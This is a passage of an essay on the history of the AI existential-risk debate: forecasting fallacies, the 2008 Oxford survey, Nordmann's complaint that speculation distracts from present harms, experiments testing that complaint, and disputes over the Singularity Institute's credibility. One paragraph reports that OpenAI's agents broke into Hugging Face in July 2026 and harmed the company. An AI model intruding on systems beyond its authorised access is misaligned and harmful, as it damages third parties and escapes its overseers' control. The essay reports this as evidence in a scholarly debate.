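Another reader found a weakness in Nielsen's method, which is that splitting a step in two lowers the sceptic's final answer. For example, part of the third step could become a separate step before it, in which the machines have to care about the physical world instead of retreating into virtual ones. If a reasonable person can give each half a probability anywhere from 20 to 90 percent, the lower limit for the old third step falls from 20 percent to 4, and the sceptic's final answer falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500. The reader could easily think of more steps.

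Nielsen replied that the extra step shouldn't change the total. The two new probabilities must multiply to the old one, because they describe the same event. If splitting a step cuts the total to a sixteenth of what it was, at least one of the new probabilities is too low. He was right about the mathematics, but his reply also weakens his own lower limit of 1 in 500, which depends on his choice of three steps. With six steps at a minimum of 10 percent each, his sceptic would have reached one in a million and sounded just as reasonable.

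Yudkowsky later called this mistake the *multiple stage fallacy*, in which someone lists many things that must happen, gives each a modest probability, and multiplies them into a tiny one. Ten steps at 80 percent each come to only 11 percent, and many people feel immodest going above 80 percent for anything. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* was the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's reasoning implied a 25 percent chance, while Trump's probability on prediction markets was 74 percent.

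The most common mistake is forgetting to assume, when estimating the chance of each step, that the earlier steps succeeded. A commenter illustrated this with a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing a hundred blue ones in a row is one in three, because once the first is blue, the rest must be. Similarly, if somebody has built a human-level AI, then AI research has gone well, so the later steps would probably be more likely than they look now.

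Dividing claims into steps is still useful. It let readers see which of Goertzel's four premises he doubted. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, inflating a probability by listing many separate ways for a thing to happen. Ten independent routes to disaster at 10 percent each give a total of about 65 percent, and a writer who wants to alarm people can always raise the total by adding more routes.

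### The Oxford survey

The organisers of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in July 2008 handed out an informal survey, asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
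| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Participants thought nuclear war far more likely to kill a billion people than to kill everyone, but the two medians in the AI row are the same. They seem to have accepted the Institute's view that a machine able to kill a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone. They also thought AI less likely than ordinary war or disease to kill a million people, so they weren't giving high numbers to whatever sounded dramatic.

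Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They also warned about two biases. People overrate whatever comes easily to mind (the availability heuristic), and they think a danger is more likely when somebody lists its parts separately (unpacking bias). Their report doesn't give the number of people who answered.

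The sample is a larger problem. People who travel to a conference about global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most. Yudkowsky gave the only talk specifically about AI, so some respondents may have been repeating what they had just heard. A defender of the survey suggested that the respondents gave high estimates because they knew the most. That is possible for pandemics and nuclear weapons, but less plausible for AI, since few of those present worked on it. AI researchers also gave a median of 5 percent in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, though the question was different and had no deadline of 2100.

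For anyone who accepts the 5 percent estimate, the risk is much too high to compare with Pascal's mugger. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 5 percent chance of collapsing would close it. But we can't infer from the estimate what the respondents believed about the Institute's argument, because nobody asked them how likely superintelligent AI was to exist by 2100. A person who answered 5 percent might have thought there was a 10 percent chance of such a machine and a 50 percent chance that it would kill everyone if it existed, or a 50 percent chance of the machine and a 10 percent chance that it would kill everyone.

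## Whether talk of distant danger drew attention from present harms

The ethicists' main complaint about the warnings was that worrying about a distant danger used up time and concern that people needed for problems they already had. They didn't have to prove that the danger was imaginary, because someone could accept that AI had a 5 percent chance of ending humanity this century and still think that ethicists in 2008 had more urgent work to do. The AAAI panel had something similar in mind when it proposed turning attention back to shorter-term challenges.

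The complaint is still common, and some who make it use the word "fear-mongering". In 2023 the editors of Nature told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" but that serious discussion of "actual risks" is.

### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the most careful version of this complaint in *If and Then* (2007), a year before he criticised the singularity in IEEE Spectrum. He was writing mostly about nanotechnology and human enhancement. He objected to sentences that begin with something a technology might one day do and end with a consequence that needs immediate attention, because by the end readers have stopped asking whether the first half is true.

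One of Nordmann's examples is about ageing. He considered it perfectly legitimate to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. But this easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts that research can soon bring immortality is complicit in murder. He called this *foreshortening* the conditional. The uncertainty expressed by the "if" disappears, although nobody has learned anything new about ageing.

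The same thing happened to Goertzel three years later. His critics left out the "if" when they accused him of committing the Holocaust. He also left out a different "if" when he joked about people killing his grandmother.

Nordmann mentioned human-level AI only briefly, in a passage about Bostrom. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann thought this reversed the burden of proof. People who warn about global warming have to produce evidence for it, but Bostrom seemed to want human-level AI taken seriously merely because nobody could be sure it was impossible. Nordmann compared him to creationists, who argue that biologists should accept creationism as just another unproven theory because they can't offer absolute proof of evolution.

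The comparison is unfair, because biologists have an enormous amount of evidence for evolution and in 2007 nobody had comparable evidence against human-level AI by 2050. Bostrom's request also looks modest compared with the dates that researchers gave in AI Impacts' latest survey. But Nordmann was right that "you can't rule it out" is a very low bar, since Goertzel's hungry aliens can't be ruled out either.

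Nordmann's central claim was that "ethical concern is a scarce resource and must not be squandered on incredible futures". He gave examples of what he thought ethicists were missing. While some of them discussed privacy in an age of mind-reading machines, surgeons were already putting electrodes into the brains of patients with tremors or severe depression. Switching the electrodes on could restore a nearly normal life, but it also affected mood, and Nordmann found the idea of a person with a remote control disturbing. Engineers were building radio tags and sensors into everyday surroundings, which would influence how people behaved even without implants. New materials might matter as much as plastics had in the twentieth century.

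He thought the public had handled global warming in a better order. People first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it, without asking ethicists to prepare for life in a flooded world. He doubted, though, that they were doing enough to slow it.

Nordmann accepted the use of imaginary cases. Philosophers have always used them, he wrote, and take them seriously enough to learn from but not to believe. He also accepted some forecasts, and suggested that people could recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking, for example, whether anyone was using the vision behind it to justify currently funded research. In 2007 AGI barely passed that test, since only a few small projects like Goertzel's were trying to build it. It passes easily today, when some of the world's richest companies say they are working towards AGI. By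 Nordmann's rule, ethicists should now be questioning that vision, though he would probably want them to ask first why anyone wants such a machine and who would control it.

### His grandmother's lifetime

Believers in the singularity said that technology was advancing faster than ever. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, answered by comparing his grandmother's lifetime with his own. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, all antibiotics and most vaccines. In that time, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen computers improve enormously and the contraceptive pill change the culture. He had also watched men walk on the moon, "with little to come of it", and nanotechnology had not yet affected his life.

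The result depends on which inventions you count and how much weight you give them. One reader of the magazine's website started with the same impression as Nordmann, but decided he was wrong as he listed what had changed since about 1957, including dental implants, cheap air travel, satellites and mobile phones.

Nordmann's other example was better. In 2002 a person with implanted electrodes could send a computer 2 bits a minute by concentrating. Four years later the rate was 40 bits, or five letters, a minute. The draft minutes of a workshop on such devices suggested that if progress continued at a similar rate, communication might be as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann joked about this projection that computers would presumably soon afterwards be transmitting our thoughts before we had them.

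The date doesn't follow from the numbers. If the speed kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would reach the speed of speech, 150 words a minute, in about 2013. If it kept rising by the same amount each year, a patient in 2020 would manage about 22 letters a minute. The two data points are consistent with both projections, and with progress stopping in 2007. Nordmann's own objection was about how the device worked. Patients had to concentrate hard to send each bit, which was far more tedious than talking. Researchers would need to know much more about how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain to remove that obstacle, and they couldn't predict from past speeds when they would know it.

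This is a strong argument against Kurzweil's kind of extrapolation. Nordmann observed that the idea of the singularity was popular "among enthusiasts and doomsayers alike", but he didn't discuss what the doomsayers predicted. The reader who had made the list noticed this omission. He wrote that a history of accelerating technology would only be supporting evidence, and that the real question was whether anybody could muster enough computing power to make an AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky and his colleagues would have agreed with Nordmann that faster chips alone would not produce such an AI.

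In the same article, Nordmann repeated that fantasies were diverting public debate from real moral problems. His example was the fear that doctors would soon be telling patients about diseases that nobody could cure. He argued convincingly that this was much further off than people assumed, because doctors already had more measurements than they could use. But he didn't show that this fear had led anyone to neglect another problem.

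### Roache and the cost of being wrong

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in the journal that had published *If and Then*. She thought the question of speculation was a distraction. If ethicists discussed only what already existed or was very likely to arrive, she argued, scientists would get no guidance while they could still change direction, and some of the most important ethical projects would be off limits. She believed people should focus on whatever would most promote what is valuable, which sometimes means preparing for something unlikely. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can also justify such preparation if the loss would be severe enough.

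Nordmann had no good answer to the first part. A technology is much easier to change before people have built factories and careers around it, so waiting until problems appear means responding late to many of them. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation about computing can raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. In the second part of the reply, Roache tells ethicists to compare the benefits of worrying about different things. Like all expected-value arguments, this is weak when the estimates are poor, and in 2008 any estimate for human-level AI was a guess.

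Some ethicists had suggested that raising an irrelevant concern did less harm than being caught unprepared. In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and the science policy scholar Arie Rip cited Roache's article and replied that this view ignored the *opportunity cost*, meaning the other questions those ethicists could have been working on. Their example was remote electronic monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how people dealt with doctors and hospitals and had received relatively little attention.

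By then both sides accepted that ethicists should weigh one use of their time against another. They disagreed about what the comparison would show, a factual matter that neither side had measured. Nordmann and Rip gave some relevant figures, but these only partly help their case. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto had complained that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Six years later the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought that promoters' grand visions were part of the reason for this demand for ethical work. Without talk of mind-reading machines, nanotechnology might never have attracted some of the money and people, which then wouldn't have been available to study patient monitoring either.

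Past scares give mixed evidence. King, Whitaker and Jones discussed several in *Speculative Ethics*, including "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines might consume the world. Eric Drexler, who had described the scenario in 1986, later complained that the fears were "interfering with current research". King and colleagues thought it likely that grey goo had taken attention that should have gone to duller problems, such as whether nanoparticles were toxic. But they also mentioned that some environmental groups had apparently used the fear to win support for their complaints about companies profiting from technology. If so, the scare also drew attention to a present harm.

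In the clearest case of displacement that King and colleagues described, ethicists who discussed stem cells had concentrated on the moral status of embryos and neglected informed consent, the exploitation of women, and the ownership of cell lines. Researchers were destroying embryos at the time, so the concern was not speculative. A present issue can therefore crowd out other present issues if people feel most strongly about it. King and colleagues were more positive about the Human Genome Project, which set aside 5 percent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. The medical revolution this work prepared for arrived much more slowly than expected, but the work still helped governments write rules on genetic information.

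Nordmann's point about the vanishing "if" still holds, and people on both sides of the AI dispute could have used it. His claim about scarcity is plausible for a single ethicist, whose time is limited, but much weaker for a whole society, where a new worry can attract new money. He also argued that we can't coherently imagine ourselves as enhanced beings, but this has little bearing on AI, because nobody needs to imagine being a machine to wonder whether one might be dangerous. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the method of ethical study depends on how mature the technology is. This is sensible but hard to apply to AI, because people have never been able to agree on how mature it is.

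### What people might do with robots

Some researchers thought the public was afraid of the wrong thing. In a 2008 reply to Joy's essay, Selmer Bringsjord, a logic and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued that Joy had not shown that robots threatened humanity's future. He thought people should instead fear what some humans would do with robots.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, gave more specific warnings in 2008 and 2009, about armed robots and about robots that look after children and old people. He doubted that a machine could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian. He also worried that busy parents would leave children for hours with a robot that could keep them physically safe but couldn't give them proper care. Neither danger requires an intelligent machine, and an armed robot may well be more dangerous if it is unintelligent.

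Sharkey knew that people might call him an alarmist too. In the title of a 2008 article, he asked whether he was a Cassandra or a false prophet of doom. Armed robots existed by then, but people still decided whether to fire, so he was warning about where military plans were heading. Researchers likewise knew very little about how a childhood spent with robots would affect people. His warnings were about a nearer future than Yudkowsky's and needed fewer assumptions, which is a good reason to give them more weight. But he was also extrapolating, and a strict ban on speculative ethics would have ruled out his warnings too.

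Wallach and Allen took a more practical approach to machine ethics, writing about how to design artificial moral agents. Their book *Moral Machines* was partly a response to computers already making decisions without anyone watching. They expected one of these computers to cause a catastrophe within a few years, and they thought engineers should start making such systems somewhat sensitive to moral considerations long before anyone built an AGI.

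None of this conflicts with the Institute's argument. A robot can do harm by obeying a general who misuses it or by pursuing a badly chosen goal in a way no general wanted, and Goertzel worried about both.

### Testing the distraction claim

For years people argued over whether talk of distant danger distracted from present harms, but they didn't test it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments on a total of 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had another 4,800 Americans.

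Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms, and a third about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ between these groups. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated statements about whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how likely that outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

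If talk of extinction distracts people, participants who read about it should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences Hoes and Gilardi found.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

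Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, only the +0.18 was clearly more than chance. It is the opposite of what the distraction theory predicts, because reading about extinction had made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause ordinary harm. Only the −0.42 looks like distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't reappear in the third and largest study.

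The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd, since it is hard to think of anything with a greater impact than human extinction. Many of them may not have been picturing extinction literally.

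These are good experiments, but they test only part of the complaint. The participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, so the results don't show what years of news coverage would do. More importantly, someone filling in a rating scale can give ten out of ten to job losses, deepfakes and extinction all at once, whereas a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. Nordmann's complaint was about how ethicists spent their working time, and no survey of the public can show whether a foundation moved a grant or a minister dropped a bill.

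Hoes was suitably cautious, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and cites the paper as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post fairly points out that Hoes called the existential worries "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so any bias she had was probably against the people her findings helped.

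Talk of extinction may also not hold people's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning groups and a think tank, argue that it has not produced sustained public action, and that people's concern rises more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, the warnings can't have drawn much public effort away from other causes. The finding would matter most to campaigners who worry about extinction themselves, because they would have been using a message that doesn't work.

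### The complaint after ChatGPT

Scholars have continued to make Nordmann's case. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied his phrase about foreshortening the conditional to current fears of AI escaping human control. They argued that politicians and the public have limited attention, so focusing on one possible future inevitably takes attention from something else. The neglected problems they listed included the market power of the big technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

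Bareis and colleagues examined whether the forecasts in academic writing on existential risk from AI were plausible. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of scholarly journals, found 233 entries, and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers. Many compared machines with people in misleading ways or gave precise-looking probabilities that nobody knows how to calculate. Almost none considered the chips, electricity, money or political support an out-of-control AI would need. Bareis and colleagues made an exception for Thorstad, who had argued that growth in machine intelligence would run into physical limits and declining returns from research.

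This is a useful criticism, and the economists now studying self-improvement would agree that bottlenecks matter. The critics also objected that a considerable share of the papers linked loss of control to consciousness or sentience, and that nobody has shown how a machine could acquire either. That objection does not apply to the original warning, because Omohundro's chess robot does not need to be conscious or sentient.

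The review is weak evidence of distraction. A search for papers about existential risk can find bad ones, but it can't show that anyone wrote fewer papers about biased policing. To show that, Bareis and colleagues would have had to follow both subjects over time. The small number of papers they found also suggests that universities haven't been neglecting other subjects, although, as they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place in blogs and books that they left out.

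Their political examples are more relevant, since distraction would do the most damage in laws and official speeches. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. But the EU adopted its AI Act the following year, with detailed rules on AI in hiring, policing and other everyday uses, so the speech doesn't seem to have distracted lawmakers from those subjects. Bareis and colleagues also credited the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's campaign to speed up AI.

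Their main American example was SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. Critics said it steered debate towards speculative threats. It would have set up an oversight board, required companies to test their models for safety, and made them liable for harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Anyone worried about the unchecked power of technology companies might have welcomed at least some of these measures, whatever they thought of the reasons behind them. But the bill would have done little for someone the police had stopped because of a faulty program.

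Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) unintentionally shows how close worries about distant danger and present harms can be. Grba criticised a book in which Stuart Russell warned that engineers might entrust critical tasks to powerful machines without adequate means of controlling them. He thought the warning plausible but said Russell hadn't acknowledged that organisations were already handing important decisions to flawed and harmful systems. If Grba is right, those systems were the best evidence for Russell's warning, and Russell left them out. Both men worried about people relying on untrustworthy machines, and requiring companies to prove a system reliable before using it would help with either problem.

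The events of July 2026 also made it harder to separate distant dangers from present harms. OpenAI's agents harmed an actual company when they broke into Hugging Face, and the cause was the sort of behaviour that critics had been calling speculative since 2007. Some of the investigators who then read the agents' messages had spent years studying how people might lose control of AI.

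## Motives, manner and credibility

In August 2010 two LessWrong readers who wanted people to think about existential risk published complaints about the Singularity Institute, though neither claimed that AI was safe. One thought the Institute's staff were making the subject look ridiculous. The other donated to the Institute but couldn't find the evidence to support its warnings and its requests for money.

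### The man and the meteorite

The first complaint was *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), by a graduate student in pure mathematics who signed himself "Jonah S." when he mentioned the post on GiveWell's blog. He had met many clever people whom he wanted to interest in existential risk, but most of those who knew of Yudkowsky didn't believe what Yudkowsky said. Jonah S. thought that when a speaker says something hard to believe, listeners think less of both him and his cause. In his view, they react even more strongly if they suspect the speaker of seeking status, and other people then avoid the subject so that they won't be associated with it.

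Jonah S.'s main example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar, who ran the Institute, would take over "responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would watch for another Yudkowsky. Jonah S. argued that even if the work was that important, outsiders couldn't check, so the remark would only put them off. He concluded that Yudkowsky had *increased* existential risk by saying such things and that donations to the Institute were probably doing harm. He advised donors to withhold their money until the Institute made its staff more careful.

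Jonah S. had already discussed this with people at the Institute. Carl Shulman accepted that it had somewhat damaged the cause's reputation, but thought its overall effect was good. Vassar, as Jonah S. understood him, thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be much help. Yudkowsky expressed a milder version of this view in the replies to *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, saying he would rather have "a few really good rationalists as allies" than a lot of mediocre ones who liked the idea and did nothing.

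Vassar's reported answer was poor, because a mathematician who hears that a stranger has taken charge of the planet's safety will usually be right to assume the stranger is a crank. The Institute also believed careless AI researchers might kill everyone, so it needed to persuade people who didn't already admire it.

Others defended Yudkowsky's bluntness. One reader had seen him answer awkward questions directly in online interviews where a politician would have been evasive, and warned that audiences notice hypocrisy. Another asked what he was supposed to say if a possible donor wanted to know whether his work did more good than anybody else's. A charity does have to answer that question, but it can describe the problem and its plans for addressing it without discussing who would protect the Earth in its founder's place.

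The best comment came from a reader who doubted that this was only a matter of public relations. People who study epidemics have to justify their claims to peer reviewers and government funders before they speak in public. The Institute faced no such demands, and better manners would not have changed that.

Readers also mentioned a recent episode in which Yudkowsky had deleted a post by a user called Roko, who then left the site. A newcomer called it an extreme public relations disaster. Someone else doubted that many people at that month's Singularity Summit had heard of it. The newcomer was closer to right, since the episode later became one of the best-known stories about LessWrong.

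How much harm this did is hard to say. Jonah S. relied on conversations with people he knew, and one reader replied that he had become interested in the subject entirely because of Yudkowsky's writing. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, published that October, Jonah S. admitted that his own later posts had damaged his credibility with the people he hoped to influence. In 2014 he added a note to his original post saying that he had formed a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute, and that his concerns were legitimate but mattered less than he had thought. By then AI researchers had begun to take the warnings more seriously, for reasons unrelated to the conduct of the people giving them.

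The complaint has returned whenever Yudkowsky has become more prominent. *Please Be Serious*, a later Effective Altruism Forum post by a sympathiser, says that each of his public appearances hurts the cause because he has few credentials, isn't a charismatic speaker and sometimes wears ostentatious hats.

### A castle in the air

A German reader who called himself XiXiDu wrote the donor's complaint, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (SIAI was the Institute's abbreviation). He could follow much of the reasoning on LessWrong but couldn't tell whether it had any foundation. Each estimate seemed to support another, and he called the result a "castle in the air". No third party had inspected it, yet people were donating considerable sums. "What do you expect me to do, just believe Eliezer Yudkowsky?" he asked. He also asked why, if the danger was so clear, Vinge, Hanson and Kurzweil weren't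 using all their influence to warn people, or at least giving the Institute everything they had.

Yudkowsky was preparing for the Summit and left other readers to find the links, but he answered point by point. He said that suspending judgement was not a realistic policy, and that XiXiDu should discount the Institute's claims by however much he doubted them and then give to whichever cause still looked best. He thought scientists had no reason to review such long arguments, because they would gain no prestige from it. Mostly he thought XiXiDu hadn't read enough, and told him several times to read the debate with Hanson. He also advised him to begin with a regular payment small enough to be painless, stop noticing it, and leave any bigger commitment for later.

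Yudkowsky was right that a donor has to decide on the evidence that exists. But somebody who has just asked for evidence will probably take advice about painless donations as a sales pitch, even if Yudkowsky meant it only as a tip about willpower. XiXiDu asked where to find the formulas and variables. When a reader said that XiXiDu just wanted a brochure, he replied that he knew the arguments and already donated. He was repeating objections that academics had made when he tried to interest them in the site. A brochure was a reasonable thing to want, as Goertzel found two months later when he had to write out the Institute's argument himself.

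XiXiDu also wrote to some experts. One replied that the Institute's beliefs were the musings of a high school dropout who had never written a computer program, and recommended Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* for the state of the art. Readers pointed out that Yudkowsky had published at least one program, a Python script, and that *Moral Machines* mentions him. One script doesn't make him an AI expert, but the reply was wrong on the claim that was easiest to check and contained no argument about AI.

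The Institute responded slowly to the lack of formal publications. Kaj publicised a fundraising drive that winter in *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, where he recommended several new papers and said that the Institute was "finally starting to get its paper-writing machinery into gear". He disclosed that he had been a visiting fellow there earlier in the year.

### What there was to gain

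In the discussion under XiXiDu's post, one commenter used the word "fearmongering". He argued that talk of the end of the world plays on people's fears, that caring people then rush to warn their friends, and that organisations feed on the panic. Another comment suggested that people who run charities favour utilitarian ethics because "their funding depends on it". Elsewhere on LessWrong, somebody remarked that the Institute hadn't invented "doom-mongering marketing" about machine intelligence, since de Garis and Warwick had done it earlier.

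Readers tried to find out how much money was involved. Under Jonah S.'s post, a defender of Yudkowsky offered to give $50 to charity if his salary was far above the average for researchers at similar non-profits. Somebody looked up the Institute's tax return, which listed his 2008 pay as $88,610. The median income in his town was about $69,000. Nobody supplied the average for comparable researchers, so the bet was never properly settled. His pay was over two-fifths of the roughly $200,000 the Institute spent on employees. It was a comfortable living but not a fortune, and a clever person in Silicon Valley could have earned as much more easily in other work.

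The donors don't seem to have given out of panic either. One of them, posting as Rain, reported giving more than 3 percent of the Institute's operating costs for the year on an upper-middle-class income. Given the Institute's size, that was probably around $15,000. Rain wanted a machine that could explain the universe and "save me from death and pain", so hope was at least as important as fear. Rain also thought the Institute would very likely fail in its mission in every way, and supported it because nobody else seemed to be trying.

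In 2011 the Institute was less eager for new donors than an organisation that raised its money by frightening people would have been. When GiveWell asked about its needs, staff said they were still laying the groundwork, and that a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. GiveWell's interviewer concluded that they weren't yet asking for a recommendation to new donors.

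The Institute had also tried a more hopeful message. An old page on its website, which a critic quoted on LessWrong, said that the right kind of effort might bring the Singularity a few years earlier and save millions of people who would otherwise have died. If its staff had only wanted money and attention, they would have done better to stay with that message, as Kurzweil did, than to move towards a gloomier one that was harder to promote.

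Money is therefore a weak explanation for the warnings, and status and a sense of purpose are better ones. Someone who believes he is saving the planet has a strong motive, perhaps an unconscious one, not to discover that it was never in danger. Jonah S. thought the Institute looked something like this to outsiders, although he attributed Yudkowsky's remarks to social naivety.

The Institute's opponents had little to gain in 2010 by dismissing the danger. Nobody was about to regulate AI research because of Yudkowsky, and a computer vision professor's job didn't depend on whether people feared extinction. Goertzel had more at stake, because he was trying to build an AGI and strangers were accusing him of planning mass murder. But he was also criticising an organisation that had helped fund his project and that he still advised. On balance, his interests explain his essay no better than Yudkowsky's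 salary explains the warnings.

In 2011 the computer scientist Nick Szabo made a related accusation about money, but against a different target. He thought the Singularity was basically a religious idea, and also a convenient way to market AI research to investors who like big gambles. He accepted that computers help to improve computers, but expected physical limits to flatten every growth curve. His remark about marketing fits the optimists, because investors buy a promise of enormous returns. A warning that AI might kill people would have been an odd way to pitch an AI company in 2011.

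### Whether the caution was sincere

The New Atlantis, a journal critical of much modern technology, started a blog called Futurisms in 2009 to argue with transhumanists. In the launch post, the editors promised "civil skepticism" because the futurists' technical claims seemed to depend more on wishes than on what was possible and, more importantly, because they thought the futurists' hopes for humanity were "shallow, solipsistic, and utopian". Charles Rubin, a political scientist, and Ari Schulman, a software developer, were the blog's main writers.

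Schulman objected that the people giving the warnings still wanted someone to build the technology. He called one of his posts "The Disinformation Campaign of Transhumanist 'Caution'". His usual example was Michael Anissimov, who blogged about the need to make AI friendly. When malware infected Anissimov's site, Schulman said this illustrated how foolhardy Anissimov's ambitions were. He asked how people who couldn't keep malware off a blog could hope to control machines that were reshaping their minds and their whole society.

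Little of Anissimov's side survives because he deleted it, but The New Atlantis quoted him: "I don't know jack about viruses or how they come about." He added that the journal would probably use this as evidence that the Singularity would never happen, and then wrote, "Oh wait — they already did." Schulman replied that he had never claimed any such thing, which seems to be true. Schulman also reported that Anissimov had removed a reader's critical comment, then his own jibe and finally the whole post, without telling anyone.

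Deleting the comment was rude, but it isn't evidence of insincerity. Anissimov had written in 2006 that everyone in his circle was "horribly afraid" of disaster, and he wrote it in a blog comment, which was unlikely to raise money. People can also want a technology and fear it, just as someone can want nuclear power and still insist on a containment building. The Institute had said all along that it wanted people to build AI carefully.

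Schulman's technical point was stronger than his example. He had studied AI and software verification, and said that anyone with a basic grasp of them would laugh at the idea of guaranteeing that complex software would be "friendly". Goertzel made a similar objection. If they were right, the Institute's warning became more alarming, because the precautions the Institute was relying on would not work. Schulman accepted this and concluded that people should choose not to bring about a Singularity.

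He also quoted Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI pioneer turned critic of the field, who called the belief that technology is inevitable "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". This was a fair criticism of Yudkowsky and his colleagues. They had rejected Joy's proposed restrictions partly because they doubted that anyone could enforce them, and people who think something will happen anyway can stop asking whether they should help it along. But the Institute was not doing any practical work on AGI in 2010, so it had little to feel guilty about.

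### What a motive can show

As an invented example, suppose people have warned of 1,000 possible dangers, and 50 of them are real. The table shows how much you learn from one more person's warning, depending on how readily that person warns of dangers that don't exist.

| Who is warning | Real dangers they warn about | False ones they warn about | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
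| Someone with nothing to gain | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% |
| Someone who gains by alarm | 45 of 50 | 570 of 950 | 7% |
| Someone who always warns | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 5% |

If the speaker has a motive to raise alarm, the warning raises your estimate of the danger from 5 percent to only 7, instead of 32. A warning from someone who warns about everything leaves it at 5 percent. Learning that a speaker profits from alarm is therefore a reason to ignore the speaker's word, but not to think the danger is less likely than you thought before anyone spoke.

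All of this applies only when readers are taking somebody's word for a claim. A motive, like a religious origin, makes no difference to an argument they can check for themselves, such as Omohundro's about the chess robot or Hanson's about innovations leaking to competitors.

A quarrel about Goertzel in the comments on Jonah S.'s post shows how easily people confuse a person's credibility with the soundness of his argument. One reader said that Goertzel's failure to be convinced by Yudkowsky counted for little, because Goertzel believed in psychic phenomena. Another called this a terrible argument, since being wrong about one thing doesn't make a person wrong about another. The first reader was right that Goertzel's judgement on other subjects would matter if you were relying on him as an expert witness. But Goertzel published his reasons that autumn, and his belief in psychic phenomena doesn't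 affect whether his four premises are true.

Readers in the same thread also accused one another of bias. After one dismissed XiXiDu's doubts as "motivated cognition", another warned that it is quite possible to misjudge other people's motives, and that anyone who knows you have misjudged theirs will have another reason to dismiss your argument.

A speaker's record is usually better evidence than a guess about motives. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* points out that in 1996 Yudkowsky expected the singularity in 2021, and that he once predicted nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. He was a teenager in 1996, but the nanotechnology prediction also failed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reviews old white papers and mailing lists and finds his record worse than expected. That record is a good reason to give little weight to a probability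 of doom that Yudkowsky states without showing how he reached it.

### Motives for dismissing the danger

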